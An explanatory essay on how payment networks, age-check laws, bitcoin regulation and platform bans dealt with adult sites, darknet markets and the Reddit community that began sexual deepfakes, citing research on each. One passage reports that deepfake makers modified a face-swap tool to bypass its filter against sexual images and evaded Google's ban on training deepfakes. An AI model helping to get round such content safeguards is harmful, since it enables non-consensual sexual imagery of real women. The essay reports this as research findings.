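In a chargeback, a customer disputes a card payment and the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank takes the loss. In an online sale nobody signs a receipt, so the merchant often has no proof that the cardholder agreed to pay. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard therefore monitor how many payments customers dispute, and fine banks whose merchants exceed a limit.

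Customers disputed many charges from adult sites, as they had with phone sex. Warshavsky's staff dealt with piles of bank notices about these disputes, and one employee told Rose, "With sex comes shame." Some cardholders were embarrassed when a spouse saw the bill, and others had had their cards stolen. Some merchants were also dishonest. In November 2001 a group of adult firms paid $30 million to settle government allegations that they had billed thousands of people for "free" services or for sites they had never visited.

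Banks responded by treating adult merchants as "high-risk", a category that also included gambling, and charging them more. American Express stopped handling payments for adult sites in 2000, and PayPal followed in 2003. Many small sites came to rely on specialist billing companies, whose names appeared on the customer's statement in place of the site's, giving customers some privacy. This reliance also let a few companies cut off a large part of the industry.

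The card networks' rules gradually expanded to cover content as well as disputes. Mastercard bars sales that could damage its reputation, including sales of images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value". Both phrases resemble the American legal test for obscenity, but a merchant's bank can close an account without having to prove obscenity to a jury, as a prosecutor must.

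The rules became much stricter after December 2020, when the New York Times described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, which let anyone upload videos. Mastercard and Visa stopped payments to the site within a week, and Pornhub then removed around 10 million videos from unverified users. In April 2021 Mastercard announced requirements, effective that October, for every adult site that accepted its cards. A site had to verify the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in a video and have proof of their consent. It also had to review material before publishing it and resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven business days.

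At the time, no American statute did as much as Mastercard's rule. Section 230 protected sites from most civil claims over users' uploads, and Congress did not require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, until May 2025. Mastercard's rule took effect within six months of its announcement and applied in every country where adult sites took its cards. It did not apply to sites that are funded by advertising or take other forms of payment. Vice's *Sex workers pioneered the early internet* reports that many in the industry have turned to cryptocurrency.

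These rules have helped people who appear in abusive videos, because a site that depends on card payments now has a strong reason to act on their complaints. Sex workers have borne much of the harm. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, which had brought the Reno case, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Mastercard's policy was driving lawful performers off the platforms that kept them safe. Payment companies can also threaten an entire business over part of what it sells. OnlyFans, a subscription site whose creators mostly sell sexual content, announced a ban on explicit material in August 2021 and blamed its banks, then reversed the decision within a week.

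The pressure has since spread to shops that are not mainly pornographic. In July 2025, after campaigners lobbied payment companies, the game shop Steam removed some sexual games and its smaller rival itch.io hid all its adult games from search. Mastercard said it had not asked for restrictions on any game. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule on offensive material. Processors put similar pressure on Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. It can be hard to tell who made which decision in such cases, and nobody has to publish reasons.

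### Age checks

In the 1990s a credit card also served as proof of age. Adult verification services took a visitor's card number and issued a code that worked on every participating site. But a survey cited by the National Academies found that only 3 per cent of adult sites required a card or another adult check before letting visitors past the first page, while 74 per cent showed adult content on that page. Nearly 16 per cent of visitors to adult sites in February 2002 were under 18.

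Sites had little reason to turn children away. Those paid by the click earned as much from a child's click as from an adult's, although advertisers paid less for traffic that produced few subscribers. Any age check would also drive off some adults, so the only site to introduce one would lose customers to its rivals. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, since a law can make competing sites introduce checks at the same time, although some may not comply.

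Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law aimed at commercial websites, but the courts blocked it. In 2004 the Supreme Court thought filters on home computers would probably protect children better and restrict adults less. States began passing their own laws in the 2020s. A 2023 Texas law covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check each visitor's age, for example from a government identity document, or face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

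The Supreme Court upheld that law 6–3 in June 2025, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton. The outcome depended largely on how strictly the Court examined the law. In 2004 it had used strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the Texas law burdened adults only incidentally, so the state had to meet an easier test. He reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that checking age is an ordinary way to do that, as it is for selling alcohol. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law directly burdened speech that adults have a right to see. She thought the law might survive strict scrutiny, but wanted Texas to show that it had no better option.

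In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required sites and apps that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts several methods, including photo identification, an age estimate based on a picture of the user's face, and a credit card, which British banks issue only to adults. It does not accept a ticked box stating that the user is over 18. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

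The checks have reduced visits to the sites that use them, but some activity has moved elsewhere. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared internet searches in American states with and without age-check laws. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48 per cent. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another place, rose by 24 per cent. Pornhub's owner said in October 2025 that the site's British traffic had fallen by 77 per cent. Ofcom found that daily use of VPN apps roughly doubled after Britain's rules took effect, then partly subsided. None of these figures separates children from adults, so they cannot show how many children have stopped seeing pornography.

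Supporters of the checks can accept that determined teenagers will get round them, because many children come across pornography without looking for it, often at a young age. In a 2023 survey by the Children's Commissioner for England, 27 per cent of young people who had seen pornography had done so by the age of 11. Checks on the large sites might prevent much of this exposure, though children also see pornography on social media.

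Critics of age checks object on privacy grounds that adults must give sensitive information to a company they may not trust to see lawful material. Texas forbids sites from keeping the identifying data, but visitors cannot confirm that a site has deleted it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor, which held them partly to handle appeals about users' ages. Critics also object that sites restrict more speech than the law requires. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Reddit's British checks covered forums about periods, stopping smoking and sexual assault.

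By late 2026 age checks extended far beyond pornography. Britain's rules also cover material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, so ordinary social networks have had to introduce checks. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from how they use it. California passed a law in 2025 that would require operating systems, starting in January 2027, to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age bracket to apps.

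Many of these laws targeted pornography sites first, and the Texas case gave American legislators a precedent, but it is less clear that these sites caused the later measures. Australia's government mainly cited bullying, harmful content and designs that keep children scrolling, so it might well have set an age limit for social media even if pornography sites had never had to check ages.

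## Black markets and the regulation of bitcoin

Card networks could write rules for adult sites because a site that lost its card payments had few other ways to charge, at least until some turned to cryptocurrency. No company has that power over bitcoin, the first widely used cryptocurrency. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched it in January 2009 as a way to send money over the internet without a bank, and drug dealers began using it about two years later. Today, people who buy bitcoins from a company usually have to show identification. Much of the law behind those checks was in place before the dealers arrived, although the dealers look like the obvious reason for them.

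Bitcoin's users share a public ledger, the blockchain, which records the amount, time and addresses of every payment. An address works like an account number, but anyone can create as many as they like without giving a name, so the ledger doesn't show who is paying. Investigators can connect addresses, however. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, the payer must control both, and if another draws on B and C, the same person controls all three. Once any of them leads to a name, for example through a company that checked its customer's passport, investigators can see every payment that person made or received through all three.

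Silk Road, an online market that opened in early 2011 and sold mostly drugs, accepted only bitcoin. Bitcoin payments are publicly visible but carry no names, and for Silk Road the anonymity mattered more than the visibility. Card companies could have identified buyers and refused to serve the site, and cash is anonymous but risky to post to a stranger. The site ran on Tor, a network that conceals the location of websites and their visitors, and passed payments through chains of single-use addresses to make them harder to follow. It also held each buyer's money until the goods arrived, which gave some protection to strangers who could not sue one another. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) used buyers' feedback to estimate sales of about $1.2 million a month in the first half of 2012.

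The FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013 and arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, who received a life sentence and then a presidential pardon in January 2025. *Beyond Silk Road* (2014), the transcript of a hearing held by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the month after the arrest, reports that about $1.2 billion had passed through the site. That figure is based on valuing old sales at the much higher bitcoin price of October 2013. A court later used the price on the day of each sale and arrived at about $184 million.

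Investigators have since used the ledger against some people who relied on it. James Zhong stole about 50,000 bitcoins from Silk Road in September 2012, and American investigators traced them to his house in Georgia nine years later.

Hobbyists had already built the bitcoin system when drug buyers began using it. New bitcoins go to "miners", whose computers add payments to the ledger. Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, found that 64 people or groups mined most of the coins created before February 2011. Their forum posts were often about getting the software to run. In May 2010, a programmer made the first known purchase, paying 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Thousands of people with smaller holdings joined over the following months and talked more about buying and selling. Silk Road's customers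 came after the hobbyists but were still early among people who used bitcoin as money.

### Estimates of illegal use

Christin made one of the earliest estimates of Silk Road's share of the bitcoin economy. During his study, about 1.34 million bitcoins changed hands on the site, equal to 4.5 per cent of the 29.6 million traded at exchanges, the companies that swap bitcoins for ordinary money. The true share could be as high as 9 per cent, because each sale may have involved two exchange trades, one when the buyer bought the coins and another when the seller sold them. Christin warned that the estimate was not robust.

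In *The Evolution of the Bitcoin Economy*, Tasca, Liu and Hayes (2016) instead grouped addresses on the ledger into miners, exchanges, gambling services and black markets. Gambling and black markets received 51 per cent of all inflows from April 2012 to October 2013, according to a Fintech News (2017) account of the paper. This is far above Christin's figure, partly because it covers every black market and includes gambling, which is legal in many places. Christin also compared Silk Road with a total that included a great deal of speculation, which Tasca and colleagues did not count because most trades at an exchange are recorded only in the company's own books.

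In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) tried to measure all illegal use of bitcoin. They started with 6.2 million users they could tie to illegal trade, counting each group of linked addresses as one user, so one person may appear more than once. Nearly all had sent coins to or received them from one of 17 darknet markets, sites like Silk Road that people reach through Tor. The rest had lost coins to police seizures or posted addresses on darknet forums. These users accounted for 32 per cent of bitcoin transactions and 13 per cent of their dollar value. Foley and colleagues then used two methods to estimate how many other users were involved in illegal trade.

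The network method looks at who trades with whom:

1. Put the known illegal users in an illegal community and everyone else in a legal one.
2. Check each user in turn. If the illegal community makes 40 per cent of all transactions, for example, a member stays only if at least 40 per cent of their own transactions are with that community. Otherwise they move to the legal one. The same test applies to legal users.
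3. Repeat until a complete pass moves nobody.

Someone who deals mainly with drug sellers therefore ends up in the illegal community even if never caught, and a known user who makes mostly lawful payments can leave it.

The other method, detection-controlled estimation, comes from research on offences such as tax evasion, where investigators catch only some offenders and do not catch them at random. It estimates two conditions together:

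a user is illegal if a·x + e > 0

an illegal user is detected if b·z + u > 0

Here x and z are lists of the user's characteristics, a and b are the weights the model gives them, and e and u stand for chance. A user appears in the known sample only if both conditions hold, so a small sample could mean that there are few criminals or that most escape detection. The model can distinguish these possibilities if some characteristics affect only one condition. Foley and colleagues assumed, for instance, that disguising payments was a sign of illegal use but did not affect whether police seized someone's coins, since police took everything a market held. Conversely, people who joined before the first seizure in October 2013 had more chances to be caught. The weights that best fit the observed sample are then used to calculate the probability that each user is an illegal user.

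The network method classed 29 per cent of users as illegal and the detection method 23 per cent, averaging 26 per cent. Their estimates of the illegal share of transactions were even closer and averaged 46 per cent. Illegal users accounted for 23 per cent of the dollar value of transactions. The agreement between the methods is only somewhat reassuring, because both start from the same known users and the same selection of payments.

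The last two percentages show how much smaller illegal payments were. Relative to the average for all payments,

average illegal payment = 23 / 46 = 0.50

average legal payment = 77 / 54 = 1.43

and 0.50 / 1.43 is 0.35. The average illegal payment was therefore about a third the size of the average legal one, or roughly $1,500 against $4,400 on the study's totals. Foley and colleagues' own comparison puts it at about half, because they averaged across users, so that someone who paid a hundred times counted no more than someone who paid once. Either way, the gap fits a market in which illegal users bought things and many legal users were investing.

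Timing matters more than the overall average in judging whether marginal users came early. Foley and colleagues attributed 60 to 80 per cent of transactions to illegal use for much of the period up to 2017, and found that illegal use began growing rapidly three or four years before legal use did. At the start of 2016 there were about 21 million users of each kind. By April 2017 there were 27 million illegal users and 77 million legal ones. The illegal share of users fell from a half to about a quarter, although their number grew by almost 30 per cent.

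Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, reached a far lower figure. They identified 1,043 exchanges, gambling sites, darknet markets, scammers and other entities. They then excluded the 90 per cent of the ledger's volume that did not move money between separate parties, such as change from a payment. Illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 per cent of the remaining volume, and exchanges and trading desks were involved in about 80 per cent.

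They criticized Foley and colleagues for leaving out transactions with exchanges to focus on purchases, which makes illegal payments a much larger share of the total. They also criticized the network method, which treats an address as illegal if most of its dealings are with illegal addresses. Criminals often send money through a series of throwaway addresses to hide its origin, so the same money can count several times.

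| Estimate | Period | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christin | February–July 2012 | 4.5–9% | Silk Road sales compared with trading at exchanges |
| Tasca and colleagues | April 2012–October 2013 | 51% | Inflows to gambling and black markets |
| Foley and colleagues | 2009–April 2017 | 46% of transactions, 23% of value | All illegal use, leaving out exchanges |
| Makarov and Schoar | To the end of 2020 | Under 3% of value | Identified illegal services, scams and gambling, with exchanges in the total |

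Much of the difference comes from how the studies treat exchanges. Makarov and Schoar contrast their 3 per cent with Foley's 46 per cent of transactions, but they measured value, so Foley's 23 per cent of value is the fairer comparison. Removing the 80 per cent of volume that involved exchanges would raise their figure to 15 per cent.

The dollar amounts are harder to reconcile. Makarov and Schoar traced about $2.2 billion to darknet markets, scams and ransoms in 2020, while Foley and colleagues put illegal activity at $76 billion a year in April 2017. Repeated counting probably inflated the larger figure. The smaller one is probably too low because it includes only entities that Makarov and Schoar could identify.

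The better measure depends on the question. Makarov and Schoar found that most bitcoin activity was speculation, and they doubted that demand from criminals explained its high price. But to judge whether criminals were important among people who paid for things with bitcoin, it makes sense to exclude speculation, as Foley and colleagues did. Even the users they had identified as criminal before estimating how many more there were made about a third of those payments. Marginal users were clearly numerous in bitcoin's early years as a means of payment.

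### Record amounts and a small share

Recent estimates cover all cryptocurrencies and come mainly from two companies, Chainalysis and TRM Labs. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports that Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion flowing to illicit addresses that year, up 162 per cent from 2024 but less than 1 per cent of the volume the company could attribute. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts the figure at $158 billion, or 1.2 per cent of attributed volume. Crowdfund Insider's *Illicit Crypto Transactions Reached All-Time High in Past Year, Report Claims* gives TRM's figures for 2024 as $64.5 billion and 1.3 per cent, so the illicit share fell while the amount grew, as with bitcoin in 2016.

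Both companies sell tracing services to governments and exchanges. Reporting large amounts of crime helps sell those services, while reporting that crime is a small share of activity reassures exchanges and their investors, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run. The estimates also change a lot as the companies identify more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) gives a total of $46.1 billion for 2023, almost double the $24.2 billion the company had published a year earlier.

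Much of the 2025 increase has little to do with darknet markets. Chainalysis found that flows to entities under sanctions rose by 694 per cent. A7A5, a token backed by Russian roubles, moved about $93 billion in less than a year, according to Fortune (2026). If Chainalysis's total includes most of that, A7A5 accounts for more than half of the total. A government can also raise the illicit total by adding names to its sanctions list, and TRM cites new sanctions as one reason for the rise.

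Illicit users have largely moved away from bitcoin. In 2020 it carried roughly 70 per cent of illicit volume, according to Kim's *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%* (2026). By 2025, 84 per cent was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Ordinary users have been moving to stablecoins too.

### The rules from 2013 to 2025

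In March 2013, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces rules against money laundering, issued guidance that covered bitcoin (FinCEN, 2013). People who spent virtual currency on goods or services had no new duties. A business that exchanged it for ordinary money or other virtual currency became a "money transmitter", like a company that wires cash abroad, and had to register, set up controls against money laundering and report suspicious transactions.

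The Senate hearing, titled "Beyond Silk Road", followed in November 2013. The officials who testified were not hostile to bitcoin, and neither Mythili Raman of the Justice Department nor FinCEN's director, Jennifer Shasky Calvery, asked for a ban. Raman said that virtual currencies were not inherently illegal. Shasky Calvery pointed out that bitcoin had processed about $8 billion over the past year, while PayPal handled $145 billion in 2012. She said the challenge was to limit crime without unnecessarily burdening new businesses.

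New York went further in June 2015, when its financial regulator introduced the BitLicense, which a firm needs to exchange, store or issue virtual currency for customers in the state. Licensed firms have to identify their customers, keep records for seven years, hold enough capital and protect their systems against hackers. Several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying.

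The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its "travel rule" to cryptocurrency in June 2019. The rule requires an exchange to pass on the names of the sender and recipient when a customer sends more than about $1,000 to another exchange. The FATF cannot legislate, but it can put countries that ignore its standards on a public list, which makes banks elsewhere wary of them. By mid-2025, 99 jurisdictions had adopted the rule or were adopting it.

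In July 2025 the United States passed its first major law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, which takes effect by January 2027. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for every dollar of stablecoins they issue. The Act also subjects them to the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main law against money laundering, and requires them to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to.

### Whether Silk Road was necessary

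Most of these rules extended older ones. The strongest evidence is the 2013 guidance, which interpreted definitions that FinCEN had proposed in 2009, before Silk Road existed, and issued in July 2011. Those definitions already covered anyone who transmits "value that substitutes for currency". Shasky told the Senate that exchangers of virtual currency fitted within a "pre-existing" system. When FinCEN published the guidance, it said it was answering questions from financial institutions, law enforcement and regulators. Some of those questions may have been about Silk Road, but FinCEN based its answers on the earlier definitions.

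Prosecutors had also pursued earlier digital currencies. In 2007 the Justice Department charged e-Gold, a private online currency dating from 1996, with money laundering and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Customers needed only a working email address to open an account, and e-Gold reportedly moved more than $6 million a day at its peak, many times what Christin estimated for Silk Road. In 2013 prosecutors charged Liberty Reserve, another such currency, with laundering $6 billion. Bitcoin had no owner to charge, so regulators had good reason to focus on exchanges whether or not drug dealers used them.

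Silk Road probably brought political attention sooner. Senator Charles Schumer demanded action against the site in 2011, after a Gawker article made it famous. That notoriety may have prompted the Senate committee's inquiry. The site's closure in October 2013 cannot have done so, because ATM Marketplace's *Bitcoin called to testify before Senate committee* (2013) shows that the inquiry was under way by August.

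New York's BitLicense is the rule most likely to have been different without the black markets. New York could have relied on its general law on money transmission, as most other states did. When its regulator, Benjamin Lawsky, opened an inquiry in August 2013, he warned that virtual currencies could remain "a virtual Wild West for narcotraffickers". His public hearings in January 2014 began the day after prosecutors announced charges against Charlie Shrem, the head of a bitcoin exchange service, for helping to supply coins to Silk Road's customers. But New York had other reasons to act. It regulates many of the world's largest financial firms, and Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed in February 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins. Much of the BitLicense deals with capital and security, and these rules do more to protect an exchange's customers than to help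 drug investigators.

Silk Road had even less influence on the later rules. American banks have had a travel rule since the 1990s, and the FATF adopted one for international bank transfers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Commission proposed identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges in 2016 as part of its response to terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. The American stablecoin law mainly concerns whether issuers can repay their customers. Without Silk Road, governments would very probably have imposed much the same duties on exchanges, perhaps a year or two later, though New York might not have created a special licence.

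### Exchanges and the protocol

Identity checks became the default at exchanges soon after FinCEN's guidance. In May 2013 federal agents seized American accounts belonging to Mt. Gox because it had not registered as a money transmitter. By the end of that month, Mt. Gox required identification from anyone depositing or withdrawing ordinary money. Some large exchanges took years to follow. Makarov and Schoar found that users of Hydra, a darknet market that mainly served Russia, dealt heavily with Binance and Huobi, which did not then require identification. Binance began checking all its customers in 2021. Two years later it pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

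Commercial tracing developed alongside the identity checks. Exchanges now routinely screen deposits with software from companies such as Chainalysis, and may freeze coins that came from a darknet market or a theft. An ordinary customer can therefore have coins frozen because of what a previous owner did. Tracing companies got much of their early work from both darknet markets and thefts, and Chainalysis's founders started by investigating the missing Mt. Gox coins.

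Many exchanges also stopped offering privacy coins, which are cryptocurrencies that hide the parties or amounts of a payment. The influence of black markets is easier to see here. In August 2016 AlphaBay, then a leading darknet market, began accepting the privacy coin Monero. Foley and colleagues estimated that illegal users, who had been making about 217,000 bitcoin transactions a day, then made about 90,000 fewer a day than they otherwise would have. Some may have returned to bitcoin later. After the FATF extended its travel rule in 2019, the South Korean exchanges Upbit and OKEx Korea dropped Monero and similar coins, and Binance removed Monero in February 2024. The European Union will bar exchanges from handling such coins starting in July 2027. People can still trade them directly with each other, so removing them from exchanges probably moves some of the trade elsewhere as well as reducing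 it.

Bitcoin's own rules have changed much less. Anyone can still create an address without giving a name, and no company can reverse a payment. If one miner refuses to process a payment, another can process it. In May 2021 the American mining company Marathon began refusing to process payments linked to addresses under US sanctions, but it stopped within a month. Makarov and Schoar argued that to keep criminal money out of regulated exchanges, governments would have to restrict who can pay whom and have a monitoring company approve every transaction. Users would then depend on the kind of central authority bitcoin was meant to avoid.

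Nakamoto chose these features before drug dealers began using bitcoin, so the dealers benefited from them but did not create them. The features remain a problem for regulators. A 2026 FATF report on stablecoins, cited by Transparency International U.S. (2026), highlights misuse through "unhosted wallets", which people control without an exchange. A stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze coins even in these wallets, whereas no one can freeze bitcoin in them. American law can compel issuers under its jurisdiction to freeze coins, but it has little power over the issuer of A7A5.

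## The Reddit origin of deepfakes and the laws that followed

Unlike Silk Road's customers, who used bitcoin without changing its code, the people who made the first deepfakes wrote code themselves. Most hobbyists who swapped faces in videos used some version of that code for at least the next two years. Their Reddit forum lasted only a few months, but it led large websites to change their rules and, much less directly, had some influence on American law.

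### From research labs to a Reddit forum

Computer scientists had been altering faces in video for two decades. A 1997 system called Video Rewrite rearranged footage of a speaker so that the lips matched new words. In 2016 Face2Face transferred one person's expressions to another's face in real time, and in 2017 a team at the University of Washington made realistic video of Barack Obama that matched recordings of his voice. These teams published papers and demonstrations, but not programs that an amateur could easily run.

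The Reddit user "deepfakes" began posting his face-swapped videos in autumn 2017. His method relied on a neural network with two parts. An encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and a decoder redraws the face from that list. To swap two people's faces, the network uses one encoder for both of them and a separate decoder for each. Because both decoders depend on the same encoder, its numbers come to describe things that any face has, such as an expression, an angle and lighting. Each decoder learns what its own person looks like. If the encoder processes a picture of person B and person A's decoder redraws it, the result is A's face with B's expression:

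swapped picture = decoder A (encoder (picture of B))

The first press report, Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, appeared on 11 December 2017. Accounts differ on who set up the forum named after the user. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reports that he created it himself on 2 November. According to VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), he had been posting in an older forum for fake celebrity pornography, and his fans created the new one after the press found him. The surviving archive begins on 14 December, so the forum probably had little activity before Cole's article, whoever started it.

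In January 2018, another Reddit user released FakeApp, an easy-to-run version of the original code. On 25 January, The Next Web (2018) reported that the community had 15,000 members. By 7 February, the forum had almost 90,000 subscribers. Press coverage probably brought in many of them, and one deepfake maker later credited the media with attracting 100,000 people.

### Reddit's ban and the move to MrDeepFakes

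In the week before Reddit acted, Twitter, Pornhub, Discord and the image host Gfycat banned deepfake pornography. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February and rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography. The new rule, as quoted by the security company Sophos, covers sexual images apparently made or posted without the person's permission, "including depictions that have been faked".

Reddit also closed older forums where people had for years shared Photoshopped pictures of celebrities' and YouTubers' faces on pornographic performers' bodies. These closures are the best evidence that deepfake makers changed a norm, because Reddit had tolerated sexual forgeries made by hand until the AI versions became notorious, and then banned both. It left open several forums for non-pornographic face swaps.

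MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that the new site's forum averaged 725 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5 per cent of the Reddit forum's peak in January 2018. Some of that drop would have happened without a ban, because the peak came at the height of the publicity. The figure also leaves out people who moved to Discord or Telegram. Still, it suggests that for at least three years after the ban, other sites were far from fully replacing the Reddit forum's activity.

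MrDeepFakes then grew quickly. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that by November 2023 the site had about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people, and visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. The number of public requests for videos had more than tripled since 2021. Reddit's ban therefore seems to have slowed the community without stopping it.

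The ban also affected people who wanted to swap faces for other reasons. About half of the threads Timmerman and colleagues recovered from the Reddit forum were about technical problems, while 18 per cent were requests and 4 per cent shared finished videos. MrDeepFakes took over as the place to get help. In a sample of 30 YouTube tutorials, 57 per cent linked to one of two popular programs, and the download pages for both directed users to MrDeepFakes for discussion or support. Someone learning the technique for a student film could easily end up asking for advice on a pornography site. Timmerman and colleagues call this a "cautionary tale" about removing a whole community at once.

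### Code, lessons, commissions and rules

The Reddit user's code outlasted his forum. He or someone close to him gave it to the open-source community, and other programmers improved it. In 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, most of the world's amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight online repositories, all versions of his original. Even amateurs with harmless purposes were therefore mostly using software that began as a tool for making pornography.

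Members of MrDeepFakes also drew heavily on academic research. Han and colleagues found links on its forum to 141 software repositories, 60 of which accompanied academic papers. One paper, on matching colours between images, dated from 2001. The main developer of the most popular program on the forum appeared to have an account there, and several people who co-wrote the paper describing it appeared to be active members. GitHub disabled the program's page in August 2024 for breaking the site's terms.

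People making deepfakes often found ways around safeguards. Han and colleagues examined nine modified copies of a face-swapping program with a built-in filter against sexual images, and seven of the copies bypassed the filter. In May 2022 Google banned training deepfakes on its free cloud computers, and members soon shared ways to avoid detection. Many still complained of interruptions, and some considered buying their own hardware. Han and colleagues concluded that such bans raise the cost of making deepfakes and may deter people with less money or skill.

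MrDeepFakes members taught newcomers for free. Four in five questions on the forum got a reply, typically within a few hours. Members also shared collections of photographs of particular celebrities, almost always without charge. People willing to pay for custom videos posted 830 public requests, and sellers advertised an average price of $87.50, although most negotiations took place in private.

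The site allowed members to target only celebrities, defined partly by social media following, such as at least 100,000 followers on Instagram. Members disagreed about whether even targeting celebrities was acceptable. In the discussions that Timmerman and colleagues read, some argued that it was wrong to make pornography of anyone without consent. Others answered that a fake video harmed nobody physically, or that it was only a moving version of what people had long done with photographs. Members who discussed fraud opposed it, partly because they feared it would bring new laws.

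The celebrity rule was weak in practice. Han and colleagues checked the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them, or 14 per cent, fell well short of the threshold. They included 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, who appeared in more than 300 videos posted by two users. One buyer asked for a video of his own partner and later thanked the seller for delivering it. The true share of non-celebrities may be higher, since Han and colleagues did not check people who appeared less often. It may also be lower, since some of the 271 may have deleted their accounts after discovering the videos.

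In 2025 people were still teaching each other in much the same way. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments posted from June to November 2025 in a long-running series of threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The researchers labelled a sample by hand, then used software to classify most of the comments. Members now mostly used image generators such as Stable Diffusion instead of face-swapping programs. Their guides linked to 156 small files that adapt a generator to reproduce a particular person, covering 141 celebrities, all women.

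Medeiros and colleagues found that people who asked others to make an image rarely got one. The software they used counted only 62 of 17,702 such requests as fulfilled. It tended to undercount, so the true number is probably higher, but members clearly had a reason to learn to make images themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who taught or shared tools. Medeiros and colleagues suggest disrupting these teachers, who wrote only 1.3 per cent of the posts. That may be sensible, but the evidence is limited. More than 95 per cent of posts were anonymous, and the figure of 40 out of 71 would be more informative alongside the share of other users who had the same contact but never posted an image.

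### Deeptrace's count and the fear of political fakes

In 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, published the first large count of deepfake videos, by Ajder and colleagues. They found 14,678, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96 per cent were pornographic. Every face in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman's, and a quarter of the women were South Korean, mostly pop singers. In non-pornographic deepfakes on the YouTube channels they examined, 61 per cent of the people were men.

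Pornography made up 96 per cent of the deepfake videos Deeptrace found in 2019, but its search had gaps. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that his team had largely skipped the dark web and not gone much beyond English-language sites. Nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography held 90 per cent of the videos, and such sites are easy to find and count. A political forgery that fools people is much harder to find because nobody has labelled it as a deepfake. Even so, Deeptrace would have to have missed more than 13,000 non-pornographic videos for pornography to be less than half of the total.

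Journalists and politicians worried mainly about politics. In 2018, VICE criticised the media for concentrating on possible political hoaxes instead of the women deepfakes had harmed. The law professor Danielle Citron also looked beyond pornography at first. Her early essay *Deep Fakes* called the sexual videos "just the tip of the iceberg" and warned of a crisis for national security, democracy and privacy. But she also spoke about the harm to women in Deeptrace's report, where she described the videos as terrifying and silencing and said they could make it hard for victims to keep a job.

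The fear of political fakes had some basis. In Gabon, people's knowledge that deepfakes existed contributed to a political crisis. At the end of 2018 the government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been absent from public life for months. He looked odd in it, and a politician and many social media users declared it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong with him. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation.

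The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, but it did nothing for the women depicted in deepfake videos. Nor did a law Congress passed that December, which ordered the intelligence agencies to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and to warn it of any aimed at American elections.

The states dealt with sexual fakes sooner. In July 2019, Virginia extended its "revenge pornography" law to cover falsified images. Texas followed in September with a law against deceptive videos intended to influence an election in the 30 days before the vote. In October, Tech Times (2019) reported, California passed two laws, one restricting deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election and another letting people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves.

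Virginia's law is the one most clearly connected to the Reddit forum. People had been pasting women's faces onto naked bodies for decades, but Virginia did not add fakes to its law until 2019, probably because of the publicity the year before. But a state law does little against someone who lives elsewhere. Gockel (2024), in *The Current State of Pornographic Deepfakes*, notes that a Californian victim could not rely on California's law if the person responsible was outside the state.

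National attention turned to sexual images in 2023 and 2024. Teenagers in several American schools used AI to make fake nudes of classmates, and in January 2024 sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. Gockel describes the public outrage as unprecedented, and the White House called for legislation. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a newer California law on election deepfakes, ruling that it probably violated the right to free speech.

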